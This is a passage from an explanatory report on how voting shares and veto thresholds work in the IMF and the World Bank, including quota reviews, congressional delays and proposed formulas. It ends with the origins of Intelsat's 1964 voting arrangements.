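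Opponents in Congress had other objections. Some disliked the IMF's large loans to Greece and other European countries, and some did not want to make permanent the money the United States had offered during the crisis. Others saw no reason to strengthen emerging economies in a body where the United States already had a veto. In March 2014 the Senate removed the measure from a Ukraine aid bill so that the rest could pass.

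The delay affected every member, since no member's quota could rise until the amendment was in force. On 17 December 2015 the IMF was still extending the deadline for consents by another six months, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015). The same paper extended the deadlines for the 2008 reform and for the Eleventh General Review, which dated from the 1990s. A few members can go many years without consenting to an increase and not stop the rest, but the United States could not delay without stopping everyone.

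President Obama signed the approval into law the next day as part of a large spending bill. Congress also used the bill to press the IMF to end an exemption that had let it lend to Greece despite doubts about whether Greece could repay. The IMF dropped the exemption in January 2016. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and the quota increases followed.

China's share of world output had meanwhile risen from about 9 to about 15 percent, a gain of six points and more than twice what the package added to its share of the votes. China had also become impatient enough to set up its own development bank, which opened that month.

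The long delay is good evidence that the 85 percent rule can hold up a reform. It is not evidence of a government defending its veto, because the package left the veto intact and the administration supported the package. If the administration had used its veto in 2010, it would have had to explain itself to the other members, whereas Congress could delay the reform simply by not acting.

### The proposal to split the package

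In April 2014 the G20's finance ministers said they would ask the IMF for other options if the United States had not ratified the package by the end of the year. One option was to separate the quota increases from the amendment, so that the increases could take effect once members with 70 percent of quotas had consented, while the amendment awaited approval by Congress.

The American quota could not rise without an act of Congress. If all the other members had received their new quotas while the American quota stayed at SDR 42 billion, total quotas would have come to about SDR 436 billion. The United States would have held 9.7 percent of quotas and a little over 9 percent of the votes, far too little for a veto. Congress could have restored the veto later by approving the increase.

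The split would have changed the terms of a quota increase, so it also needed 85 percent of the votes, and the United States could have blocked it. Even so, the idea put some pressure on Congress. An administration that agreed to the split would have been betting that Congress, which had failed to act for years, would act in time.

### An equal increase for everyone

The Fifteenth General Review ended in 2020 without a quota increase. The Sixteenth ended on 15 December 2023, when the governors approved a 50 percent increase with 92.86 percent of the votes. Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* that total quotas are to rise from SDR 476.4 billion to about SDR 715 billion.

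Every member's quota goes up by 50 percent, so shares don't change. Ethiopia's quota would rise from SDR 300.7 million to about 451 million, and its share would stay at 0.06 percent. China would pay in 50 percent more, and its share would stay at 6.4 percent. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase without any redistribution unprecedented in recent history. The governors acknowledged that shares needed to change and asked the Executive Board to find ways to change them, including a new formula, by June 2025.

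The United States had favoured an equal increase, and it is natural to suppose that it was protecting its veto. The arithmetic only partly supports this. If members enlarge total quotas by a fraction g and divide the whole increase by the formula, a member's new share is

(old share + g × calculated share) / (1 + g).

Based on the shares that Colodenco and colleagues give, a 50 percent increase (g = 0.5) would have raised China's quota share from 6.40 to 9.14 percent and its share of the votes to about 8.7 percent. The American quota share would have fallen from 17.43 to 16.55 percent, and the American share of the votes to about 15.7 percent, still enough for a veto. It would have taken an increase of about 150 percent to bring the American share of the votes down to 15 percent.

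So members could have moved a good part of the way towards the formula in 2023 without ending the United States' veto. The veto explains why the United States would resist the formula in full, but not why no shares moved at all. Other members also stood to lose quota share. Japan's share is 2.13 percentage points higher than the formula gives it, and France's is 1.30 points higher. Rivalry with China probably mattered too, since the United States could object to China's rise to 8.7 percent even if its own veto was safe. An American share of 15.7 percent would also have left little room for further cuts at the next review without ending the veto.

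### Waiting for 85 percent again

The 2023 increase came without an amendment to the Articles, but members set a higher threshold for consent than in 2010. No quota can rise until members with at least 85 percent of total quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). They included China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, India and Russia, but not the United States.

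Under the 70 percent threshold of 2010, the increase would already have been in force. If all the other members had consented, their quotas would have grown by half while the American quota stayed the same. The United States would then have held about 12.3 percent of quotas and lost its veto. The higher threshold protects it from this outcome.

The United States has 17.43 percent of quotas. All the other members together have 82.57 percent, which is too little for the increase to take effect without American consent. On the October 2025 figures, American consent alone would have raised the total to about 90 percent, more than enough even if none of the 58 other members that had not yet consented, including Italy, Mexico and Ethiopia, did so.

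A second condition is that lenders with 90 percent of the New Arrangements to Borrow must agree to reduce their credit lines. By the same date, 38 of the 40 lenders, with 83.90 percent of the total, had agreed. The United States and one other lender had not. Together they hold the remaining 16.10 percent, nearly all of it American, so the United States can also keep this condition from being met.

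The deadline for consents has moved repeatedly. It was originally 15 November 2024.

| Date of decision | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

The last of these decisions appears in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). Extending a deadline takes only a majority of the votes cast on the Executive Board, so the United States cannot end the increase by blocking an extension. At each deadline up to May 2026, the Board extended the period by six months, and it could extend it again by the same simple majority after 15 November. Each extension also keeps the 2010 increase open for two members that had not accepted it by October 2025.

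The delay in the quota increase has done the IMF little immediate harm. The IMF has maintained its lending capacity with bilateral loans from governments and central banks, which the increase is supposed to replace. By October 2025 lenders had extended about 86 percent of these loans, and the loans that were not extended had reduced the IMF's lending capacity by only about 2 percent. IMF staff described the institution as adequately resourced. Because the loans limit the harm from delay, they also give Congress less reason to hurry.

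In June 2026 French Hill, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, proposed legislation that would let the United States consent to an increase in its quota. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) would authorise an increase of SDR 41,497.1 million, which is half the present quota and about $56 billion at $1.35 to the SDR. The American credit line would fall by SDR 9.2 billion, or about $12 billion, but unlike in 2010 the reduction would cover only part of the increase. The authority would take effect only once Congress provided the money in a separate appropriations act, so Congress would have a second opportunity to refuse.

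Approval was still outstanding on 14 October 2026, when Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States was working to secure it, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). He also said that the IMF had sufficient resources, which a member of Congress could cite as a reason to vote against approval.

### The Diriyah principles

The Executive Board did not produce a new formula by June 2025. In April of that year, the Diriyah Declaration had called for progress in stages, starting with a set of general principles. A year later, the IMF (2026) set these out in the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, which are to guide the Seventeenth General Review and later ones.

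Under the fifth of the eight principles, adjustments to quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and reduce gaps in representation, while protecting the shares of the poorest members. They should also avoid "excessive change", up or down, in any member's share in a single review. According to the preamble, members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets the standards they set for it, and they have agreed to work on a new one.

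The principles do not define excessive change, and the definition would affect how quickly China's quota share could rise. Its calculated share is 8.21 percentage points above its actual share. The 2010 package raised its actual share by about 2.4 points. If each review did the same, closing the gap would take four reviews, or up to 20 years at one review every five years. With a limit of one point per review, it would take nine reviews and more than 40 years. Both estimates assume that the gap stops growing and that every review succeeds.

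A limit still has some advantages. Fearon and Powell's work on shifting power suggests that a declining party is more likely to accept a loss if it comes in small steps, and the United States, Japan and France would all lose share under the formula. A limit also protects small countries, whose calculated shares can swing with capital flows. But it does not solve the problem at 15 percent of the vote, where one more small step would remove the American veto. Gradual change also works only if each review shifts shares, and neither of the last two changed China's.

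Another principle is that all members should promptly carry out the commitments from completed reviews. The United States is the obvious target, although the text does not name it.

Bessent said in October that future reviews should depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and he cited the Diriyah principles in support. He also said that any change in shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy and follow a new formula. His reading leaves out the fifth principle's statement that general reviews provide an opportunity to consider both the IMF's resources and the distribution of shares. Members normally change shares by distributing quota increases unequally. If there can be no increase until the IMF is short of money, and the United States thinks the IMF has enough, China's share will stay where it is.

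China has complained about its share for years, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and its central bank governors have regularly called at IMF meetings for shares to reflect members' economic weight. In July 2025 the finance ministers of the BRICS countries, including China, asked for a new formula that would give more weight to output and purchasing power and better represent low-income countries. China wants the redistribution that the Sixteenth Review postponed. The United States accepts it in principle, but only once the IMF needs more money and a formula has been agreed, and it can use either condition to refuse.

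### Applying the current formula in full

Colodenco and colleagues worked out what would happen if the IMF reset all existing quotas to match the 2008 formula. They used the IMF's 2024 update of the calculated shares, with data up to 2022, and then added the basic votes.

| | Quota share now | Quota share by the formula | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | −2.65 |
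| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | +8.21 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | −2.13 |
| Euro area and Britain | 26.48 | 22.07 | −4.40 |
| Emerging Asia without China | 6.58 | 9.05 | +2.47 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.92 | 6.46 | −1.46 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.53 | 2.72 | −0.80 |

The American share of the votes would fall from 16.49 to 13.99 percent, and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. Neither country could block a decision alone if passing it required 85 percent of the votes. The euro area and Britain together would still have enough votes to do so.

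In practice, the United States would lose less than this suggests. With 13.99 percent of the votes, it would need partners with just over 1 percent to stop a quota change, and any one of several allies, such as Canada, could supply that. China would be in almost the same position. It would need partners with just over 1.16 percent, compared with nearly 9 percent today, and either Brazil or Russia could supply that with anything like its present share. An American official might well mind China's gain more than the loss of the United States' ability to block changes alone.

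The formula would do little for most developing countries. Emerging and developing economies other than China would together lose a quarter of a point, because losses in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East would exceed gains in Asia. The poorest quarter of members would lose 0.59 points. India would gain 0.89, but some rich countries would also gain, including Switzerland (0.68) and Singapore (0.63). The formula would mostly shift quota share from the United States, Japan and Europe to China, although campaigners often present quota reform as a transfer from rich countries to poor ones.

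The simulation measures how far actual quotas have drifted from the formula. Nobody expects the IMF to reset every quota at once, since each country facing a cut would have to consent to it. The simulation's base years also include the pandemic, which Colodenco and colleagues think distorted the results against emerging economies.

The word "underrepresented" can also mislead, because it depends on the measure used. The Congressional Research Service applies it to the United States as well as China, since the American share of world output at market exchange rates is well above its share of the votes. But the American quota is too large under the IMF's formula, which gives weight to output at purchasing power parity (PPP), where the American share is smaller, and to openness, where a country with a huge domestic economy scores low. The formula also compresses the shares of the largest members.

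### Formulas designed around the veto

The United States could ask for a formula with more weight on GDP, which would raise its own calculated share, but this would raise China's too. Colodenco and colleagues tried 17 formulas, and China's share of the votes at least doubled in all of them. When they removed variability, or variability and openness together, China's share exceeded 15 percent, which would give it a veto of its own.

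They ruled out any formula that took the veto away from the United States or the euro area, or gave one to China, reasoning that members with vetoes would reject it. From the remaining formulas, they looked for those that would most help the poorest members and emerging economies other than China. The weights below are percentages.

| | GDP at market rates | GDP by PPP | Openness | Variability | Reserves | Exponent |
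|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current formula | 30 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Recommended, without openness | 47 | 38 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0.903 |
| Recommended, with less openness | 42.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.905 |
| Largest gain for emerging economies other than China | 34 | 51 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

All three alternatives raise the weight of GDP to 85 percent and drop reserves, more than a quarter of which China holds worldwide. The last alternative would raise the quota share of emerging economies other than China from 32.04 to 36.95 percent, and that of the poorest quarter of members from 3.44 to 3.98 percent. Colodenco and colleagues prefer the formula without openness, but they offer the version with less openness as a fallback because members reaffirmed the importance of openness in the Fifteenth Review and the paper doubts they would give it up.

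The exponents have a large effect on the shares. If one member's weighted average is 100 times another's, its share is 79 times as large with an exponent of 0.95 and 63 times as large with 0.9. The lower exponent raises small members' shares and keeps China's under 15 percent. There is no economic reason to choose 0.903 over 0.91. Colodenco and colleagues say openly that they designed the formula around the result, as the negotiators of 1944 did, and this makes their proposals more realistic.

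But a formula fitted this closely to current data may not last. The 2008 formula gave the United States a comfortable veto when members adopted it, but stopped doing so as China grew. If China's share of output keeps rising, a formula that now puts China just below 15 percent will eventually put it above that level. Members would then have to change the exponent again or admit that the limit on China was the real rule. In the near term, more than doubling China's share in one step would surely count as excessive change under the Diriyah principles, so any of these formulas could only guide gradual changes over several reviews.

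Colodenco and colleagues also considered raising basic votes. This would help most developing countries, but it would reduce China's share further below its weight in the world economy. They therefore recommend combining it with a larger quota for China, through either a new formula or a special increase like those of 2001 and 2006.

### Votes as a reward for good conduct

American officials have argued that a larger voice should come with larger responsibilities, and the Diriyah principles now include this idea. Under the second principle, representation entails rights and responsibilities, including effective support for the IMF and its purposes. The principle does not specify who decides whether a member has met its responsibilities.

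Hill's amendment is an example of such conditions, though it concerns a different question, the weight of China's currency in the SDR. It would require the United States to oppose any increase in that weight unless the Treasury reported that China was meeting its IMF obligations on currency restrictions, was not manipulating its exchange rate, and was giving poor countries debt relief in line with the IMF's analysis. The Congressional Research Service mentions a similar option for voting shares, in which Congress would set benchmarks for China to meet before the United States supported a change.

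The argument has some force. China is a large lender to countries that also borrow from the IMF, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese creditors have blocked some debt restructurings, harming both borrowers and international lenders. They have also used confidentiality clauses and offshore accounts to put themselves ahead of other creditors. More votes might help China defend these practices, and other members could not easily take the votes back if China broke its promises, so it makes sense for them to ask for better conduct first.

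Emerging economies reply that votes should reflect economic weight, and that the IMF needs their confidence to do its job. The G-24, which coordinates developing countries' positions at the IMF, said in 2024 that failing to correct their underrepresentation undermines the IMF's legitimacy and credibility. Colodenco and colleagues quote Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr., a former IMF director for Brazil, as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power".

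They also have a good answer on responsibilities. By October 2025 China had consented to its 2023 quota increase, even though the increase gave it no larger share of the votes, and the United States had not consented to its own. If members must carry out what they have agreed, the United States is the one that is behind. The 2008 formula does not measure conduct, and nobody has proposed reducing the American share because Congress is slow. A test that applied only to rising members would be hard to defend as a principle, though it might still be useful in bargaining.

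According to the Congressional Research Service, China has committed about $40 billion to the IMF through its quota and, beyond what the quota requires, about $63 billion through supplementary loans and credit lines, which carry no votes. The United States can conclude that the IMF can get China's money without giving it more votes. But China can withdraw this kind of support more easily than a quota. Of the 36 lenders that had extended their bilateral loans by October 2025, 29 had done so only until the quota increase takes effect or the end of 2027, whichever comes first.

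## The World Bank's thresholds and share reviews

China has 5.71 percent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, close to its 6.08 percent in the IMF, and Japan has a larger share in both. But the two bodies protect their members' voting shares differently. The United States can block a change in IMF quotas alone. At the Bank, it needs allies to block an issue of new shares, but every member can buy enough of the new shares to keep its percentage.

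### Votes in the Bank's four arms

The World Bank's main arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends to middle-income countries and to poorer ones that can afford to borrow. Each of its 189 members has one vote per share, plus an equal portion of the basic votes, which make up 5.55 percent of the total. In 2018 members agreed to increase the number of shares to 2,775,130. If they buy all of them, there will be about 2.94 million votes, including about 863 basic votes for each member.

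Under this agreement, the United States would hold 15.87 percent of the votes, Japan 6.83 percent and China 5.71 percent, according to *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025). Actual shares differ a little because some members have been slow to buy their shares. By September 2025, members had bought 86.67 percent of the IBRD shares on offer since 2018, according to the *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025) of the Development Committee, a group of ministers who advise the Bank and the IMF.

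Basic votes slightly increase the poorest members' voting power. Speaking as Britain's development minister, Chapman (2025) complained in *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025, Development Committee plenary* that 24 low-income countries own just 1.4 percent of the shares. With basic votes included, they have about 2 percent of the votes.

The Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* compares the voting rules of the Bank's other arms. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies, uses the IBRD's system, but its members hold different numbers of shares than they do in the IBRD. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. Its members' votes depend partly on the donations they pledge every three years and partly on membership alone.

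The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures foreign investors against political risks, adds parity votes to the votes that come with shares. Every member gets the same number of parity votes, set so that developed and developing countries have equal votes as groups. If ten rich members had 70 share votes in all and 30 poorer members had 30, two parity votes each would bring both groups to 90. A rich member that bought more shares would gain votes within its own group, but the two groups would stay equal.

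IBRD shares matter most to governments because they also determine who sits on the boards of IDA and the IFC. The same 25 directors sit on all three boards and cast different numbers of votes on each.

### From 80 to 85 percent

The Bank, like the IMF, originally required four-fifths of the votes to amend its Articles, so the United States needed more than 20 percent to keep its veto. In the 1980s Japan, by then the second-largest market economy, was buying a larger share of the Bank, and the United States accepted a smaller one. Members raised the amendment threshold to 85 percent, effective February 1989.

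The United States could now keep its veto even if its share fell almost to 15 percent. Its share was 16.34 percent just before the 2008 reforms, nearly four points too low to block an amendment under the old rule.

This was much the same bargain as the one over IMF quotas in 1976. Japan gained votes, and the United States could pay for a smaller part of the Bank while keeping its veto over amendments to the Articles. The Congressional Research Service describes the long decline in the American share at both institutions as a choice that made room for new members and reduced the country's financial commitment while protecting its veto. The higher threshold also made the Articles harder to amend, because smaller groups could now block a change. Japan, China and Germany, for example, have 16.61 percent of the votes between them, enough to block an amendment at a threshold of 85 percent but not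 at 80.

The IFC made a similar change around its 2018 capital increase, but to a different rule. The United States chose not to buy new shares, so its voting share would fall below 20 percent. Capital increases required four-fifths of the votes at the time, so the United States would have lost its veto over future ones. In 2019 Congress authorised the American governor to accept an amendment raising that threshold to 85 percent, and the amendment took effect in 2020. The IFC's case is the clearer of the two, because the same law dealt with both the capital increase and the new threshold.

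| Decision | Votes needed | Can the United States block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing new IBRD shares | 75 percent | No |
| Amending the IBRD's Articles | 85 percent, and three-fifths of the members | Yes |
| Increasing the IFC's capital | 85 percent, formerly 80 | Yes |

The United States cannot block an issue of IBRD shares, which is a major decision, without partners holding a little over 9 percent of the votes. Japan and Italy together would be enough. The Bretton Woods Project's claim that the United States has a veto over all major decisions at the Bank is therefore too broad.

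### Pre-emptive rights

When the IBRD increases its capital, its Articles give each member a pre-emptive right, like the one company shareholders often have, to buy new shares in proportion to those it already owns. A member with 10 percent of the shares may buy 10 percent of the new ones and stay at 10 percent, but it need not buy any. One member's percentage can therefore rise only if others buy less than they are entitled to.

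In this example, the four members from the first section have no basic votes and own 1,000 shares. A has 400, B 300, C 200 and D 100. D's economy has grown, and the members want to raise its stake from 10 percent to 20. If A, B and C don't buy any new shares, the body can issue 125 and sell them all to D, which then has 225 of 1,125, or 20 percent. The percentages held by A, B and C all fall in proportion.

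If C insists on its right, it buys a fifth of the new shares, so the body has to issue more of them to bring D to 20 percent. If A insists as well, the body has to issue 500 shares, of which A buys 200, C buys 100 and D buys 200. B buys none and loses all ten of the percentage points that D gains.

| Members that claim their full portion | New shares needed | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
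| None of A, B and C | 125 | 35.6% | 26.7% | 17.8% | 20% |
| C | 167 | 34.3% | 25.7% | 20% | 20% |
| A and C | 500 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A, B and C | No number is enough | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

B has good reason to insist too, and if it does, D stays at 10 percent however many shares the body issues. Each refusal increases the loss for the members that have not refused, so it's easier to persuade everyone to give up a little than a few to give up a lot.

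The right is weaker than the veto Vestergaard and Wade describe, which every member would have over any loss of share. C can protect its own 20 percent, but it cannot stop D from gaining share at A's and B's expense. C also has to pay for the shares, and a government whose parliament refuses the money will lose share.

For the United States, however, the right is a useful second safeguard. If the Bank issued enough shares to add 6 percent to the total vote, and the United States bought none, the American share would fall from 15.87 to just under 15 percent and the United States would lose its veto over amendments. The 2018 agreement increased the number of shares by 22 percent. The United States could not have blocked an issue of that size on its own, but it could keep its percentage by buying its portion. If Congress was slow to provide the money, the other members could still buy theirs.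 But at the IMF, congressional delay held up everyone's quota increase for five years.

Vestergaard and Wade want to remove pre-emptive rights from the Articles and consider this essential to the Bank's future. It would be extraordinarily hard, because the right is one of three provisions that the IBRD can change only if every member accepts, so even 85 percent of the votes would not be enough.

### The reforms of 2008 and 2010

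Until 2008 the Bank had mostly followed the IMF's distribution of votes. Basic votes had fallen from more than 10 percent of the total to 2.8 percent, much as they had at the IMF. A first round of reform in 2008 raised them to 5.55 percent, and a second in 2010 redistributed shares.

Together the two rounds moved 4.59 percentage points of the vote to a group that the Bank calls developing and transition countries. China gained 1.67 points and overtook Germany, Britain and France. Japan lost nearly a point and the United States about a third of a point. The group includes South Korea, Singapore, Poland and Hungary, even though all four are well-off.

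| | Developing and transition countries | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 42.60 | 2.78 | 7.84 | 16.34 |
| As agreed in 2010 | 47.19 | 4.45 | 6.89 | 15.98 |
| As agreed in 2018 | 47.40 | 5.71 | 6.83 | 15.87 |
| 2020 review | No new shares | | | |
| 2025 review | No new shares | | | |

Negotiators in 2010 allocated shares without a formula. The result was roughly what they would have reached by allocating 75 percent of the shares by economic weight, 20 percent by contributions to IDA and 5 percent to protect the smallest poor countries. Many participants told Vestergaard and Wade that the real method was a series of backroom deals. The governors agreed that they would review shareholdings every five years and that the 2010 method would not bind the next review.

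By 2018 the group's share was 46.9 percent instead of 47.19, largely because some members had not bought the shares reserved for them. Often their parliaments had not approved the purchase. A poor country has little reason to make it a priority, since holding more IBRD shares does not give it more access to loans, as a larger IMF quota would.

### The dynamic formula and the 2018 agreement

The 2015 review produced a set of principles, named after the meeting in Lima where governors endorsed them. They call for an "equitable balance of voting power", protect the smallest poor members from losing votes, and say that shareholding brings responsibilities as well as rights. In 2016 members added the dynamic formula, which gives each country a calculated share that changes as the data change:

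0.80 × GDP + 0.20 × contributions to IDA

Each variable is a percentage of the world or IDA total. GDP is the same blend as in the IMF's formula. The IDA variable gives 80 percent of the weight to a country's contributions to the last three rounds and 20 percent to its historic contributions. The Bank then compresses the results, as the IMF does. Before compression, a country with a tenth of world output scores 10 if it also supplies a tenth of IDA's money, and 8 if it has never contributed to IDA.

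Applying the formula was harder than agreeing on it and took another 18 months of talks. In 2018 members agreed to issue shares in two increases. A selective increase of 267,943 shares would mainly be used to change members' percentages, and a general increase of about 230,500 would be divided in proportion to holdings. No country was to lose more than 5 percent of its voting share.

China's share rose from 4.45 to 5.71 percent, a gain of 1.26 percentage points. Qatar had the next largest gain, 0.037 percentage points. China also took about 97 percent of the shares that other countries had left unsubscribed. Twenty-nine members gained, 92 lost and 68 stayed the same.

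The combined share of developing and transition countries rose by only half a percentage point, from 46.9 to 47.4 percent. China gained more than twice that, so the rest of the group must have lost about three-quarters of a point between them. More than half of China's gain therefore came from others in the group, which the reform was meant to help. Saudi Arabia lost the most of any member.

Vestergaard and Wade think the agreement fell far short of its stated aims, and measured by group totals, it did. But it was a substantial step for China, and several of their interviewees called the agreement no small feat because so many governments had to agree to lose something.

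### Two reviews without new shares

The next review began a little over a year later, and the pandemic soon stopped in-person meetings. The review found that 43 countries were under-represented, four of them by more than 100 percent. Directors representing groups of countries with more than half of the votes wanted to end the review without any adjustment. Groups with just over a fifth of the votes wanted to keep working on options, and groups with almost 30 percent took no position. A share issue needs 75 percent of all votes, so opponents with a little over a quarter could have blocked one.

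The 2025 review was more thorough and ended the same way. Staff ran 17 simulations for the directors. Ten tested new issues of 30,000 to 250,000 shares, and six reallocated smaller numbers of shares that members had not taken up. The last tested an increase in basic votes from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total.

The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) found in April that 45 countries were under-represented and 144 over-represented. It also reported that there was not enough support for new shares or for more basic votes, which would have required amending the Articles.

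The failure to increase basic votes is hard to explain by an American wish to keep the veto. Under the shares agreed in 2018, raising basic votes to 8 percent of the total would have reduced the American share to about 15.5 percent, still enough to block amendments. The United States would have lost its veto only if basic votes had reached about 10.9 percent, close to their share when the Bank was founded. The increase still needed American consent, however, and the committee did not say which members had objected.

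Members agreed on a package of measures to give borrowing countries more of a voice without changing anyone's votes. It includes a working group on low-income countries, research analysts for directors who represent 20 or more countries, and five more places on a training scheme that brings about 30 officials a year to Washington. These measures may help an overworked director prepare for meetings, but they don't help a member win a vote.

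Governments reacted largely in line with their interests. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Development Committee ministerial statements analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026), Britain called the measures modest. Brazil wanted a far more ambitious review in 2030 and proposed that the Bank's president should need a majority of countries as well as a majority of votes. The United States welcomed the end of the review and asked only for cheap, practical ways to help low-income countries buy the shares they had been offered in 2018.

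The committee adopted the review's report in Bangkok on 15 October 2026. At that meeting, China's finance minister, Lan Fo'an, again asked the Bank to correct the severe under-representation of some members, according to a finance ministry notice republished in Eastmoney's *蓝佛安出席2026年世界银行发展委员会第114次会议* (2026). The next scheduled review is in 2030.

### What the large shareholders stood to lose

Vestergaard and Wade interviewed more than a dozen people, including directors, Bank staff and outside observers, to find out why so little had changed. They mainly blamed rivalry between the United States and China, and pre-emptive rights, which let other governments protect their positions.

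By their account, the United States is determined to allow China no more than a marginal increase, and its allies are reluctant to oppose it. When one Western director published an article proposing that decisions require a majority of both votes and countries, officials at home asked why the director wanted to upset the Americans.

Some European countries could lose their individual board seats if shares were realigned. The Articles let each of the five largest shareholders appoint its own director, while most other members share one. When China rose to third place in 2010, Britain and France tied for fifth, and the board adopted a temporary measure so that both could keep their seats. If shares fully matched economic weight, India would also enter the top five, and Germany would be the only European country left in it.

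Japan is concerned about its rank. One interviewee said that Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea" than let China overtake it. The United States also prefers Japan in second place, because Japan usually votes with the United States.

The rich countries also share an interest in keeping more than half of the votes. One director from a rich country asked, "Since when do the customers control a bank?" Rich countries tend to take "equitable" to mean that developing countries should move towards 50 percent as a group, while under-represented middle-income countries want each member's votes to match its economy.

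The people interviewed were often explaining the motives of governments other than their own, which weakens their evidence, but the voting figures fit much of their account. Japan was five percentage points ahead of China before 2008 and is now only 1.12 points ahead. Another gain for China as large as the one in 2018 would put it in second place, even if Japan lost nothing. Developing and transition countries are 2.6 points short of half the vote. The easy concessions have been made, and the next ones would mean that some country or group loses its rank, its seat or its majority.

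The wish to protect its veto explains American resistance to changing shares less well at the Bank than at the IMF. The Bretton Woods Project reports that, under the dynamic formula, the United States, China, Britain and India are under-represented, while Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela are over-represented. A move towards the formula would not have threatened America's 15.87 percent if the United States bought the shares due to it. Its resistance makes more sense as an attempt to keep China's share down, as Vestergaard and Wade's interviewees said, or as reluctance to pay for more shares.

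### Votes for contributions

There is a reasonable case for basing votes on more than GDP. IDA depends on voluntary donations, mostly from rich countries, and large IBRD shareholders are not obliged to contribute. For this reason Vestergaard and Wade, who criticize the present distribution, call shareholding close to a free lunch. If votes depended only on economic size, a country could gain influence over the Bank's work in poor countries while leaving others to pay for it. Counting donations also gives governments a reason to donate.

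In the negotiations over the formula, developing countries reasonably argued that the interest borrowers pay on their loans should count as a contribution because it adds to the Bank's income, but the majority refused. The formula also involves some double counting, since donors already receive votes in IDA itself, and its credit for historic contributions favours countries that were rich decades ago.

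The argument can justify only a small part of China's shortfall. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's contributions have grown from 0.10 percent of the IDA round negotiated in 2007 to 3.84 percent of the one negotiated in 2021. That is still low for an economy of its size. But even if the formula gave China no credit for donations, its GDP alone would give it a calculated share of about 14.9 percent before compression, based on data for 2020 to 2022. This is more than two and a half times its share of the vote.

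Vestergaard and Wade propose two rules. By 2030 at the latest, no member's actual share could differ from its calculated share by more than 20 percent. Every shareholder with more than 0.1 percent of the Bank would also have to contribute at least as large a percentage of IDA's money as it owns of the Bank. They suggest that an American administration keen on deals might accept this if China paid more and the United States paid less and kept its veto.

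Under the proposal, China would have to increase its part of IDA's funding roughly fourfold to hold 15 percent of the shares. The United States could not cut its part below about 16 percent without losing shares and, as a result, its veto.

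## Intelsat's 1964 bargain: American control for a limited time

Intelsat's founders expected the largest member's lead to shrink, and they wrote a date for renegotiation into the treaty. In the IMF and the World Bank, members had to bargain again each time one of them wanted its votes to catch up with its economy. Intelsat's interim agreements, opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964, gave the United States 61 percent of the votes and had an American company manage the satellites. In return, the United States had to convene a conference on permanent terms by the spring of 1969.

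### Why the United States wanted partners

At the start of 1964, no country except the United States had launched a communications satellite. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), prepared for talks in Rome that February, predicted that the Europeans would need several years to launch one with their own rockets and many years to build a competing system. Without waiting for a treaty, the American company Comsat ordered its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1964 and raised about $196 million from a share issue in June, according to Comsat's tenth-anniversary history.

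The United States shared the system mostly for political reasons. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The administration also wanted to forestall AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States and had been planning its own network of medium-altitude satellites since 1960. These satellites needed costly ground stations, and most of the traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T's network would probably not have served poor countries.

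The United States had practical reasons to seek partners too. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, so other governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. Partners would also bring traffic and capital.

In the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, Congress committed the United States to building a satellite system with other nations, but nobody had worked out what kind of organisation would run it. Gilbert Carter, then the State Department's only full-time official for space communications, recalls in Seavey's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that there was "no plan at all". Some of his colleagues favoured a body like the United Nations, with one vote for each country. Carter and others thought this would become a debating society and take years to agree on anything. When Britain and Canada asked for talks that September, some officials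 wanted to refuse because they did not know what to say.

### What the partners wanted

Twenty-two European governments formed a conference to deal with the Americans together. They wanted access to the technology, contracts for their industries and a say in how the system was run. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. The State Department expected their main concern to be preventing the United States from monopolising satellite communications indefinitely.

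Comsat would have preferred to bargain with each country separately. In March 1964 Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that this was probably impossible. The Europeans had rejected bilateral talks in writing, and the British and French governments attached great political importance to acting together. Unity also mattered for voting, because Britain, the largest European investor, would have only 8.4 percent of the votes, while the Europeans as a group would have 30.5 percent.

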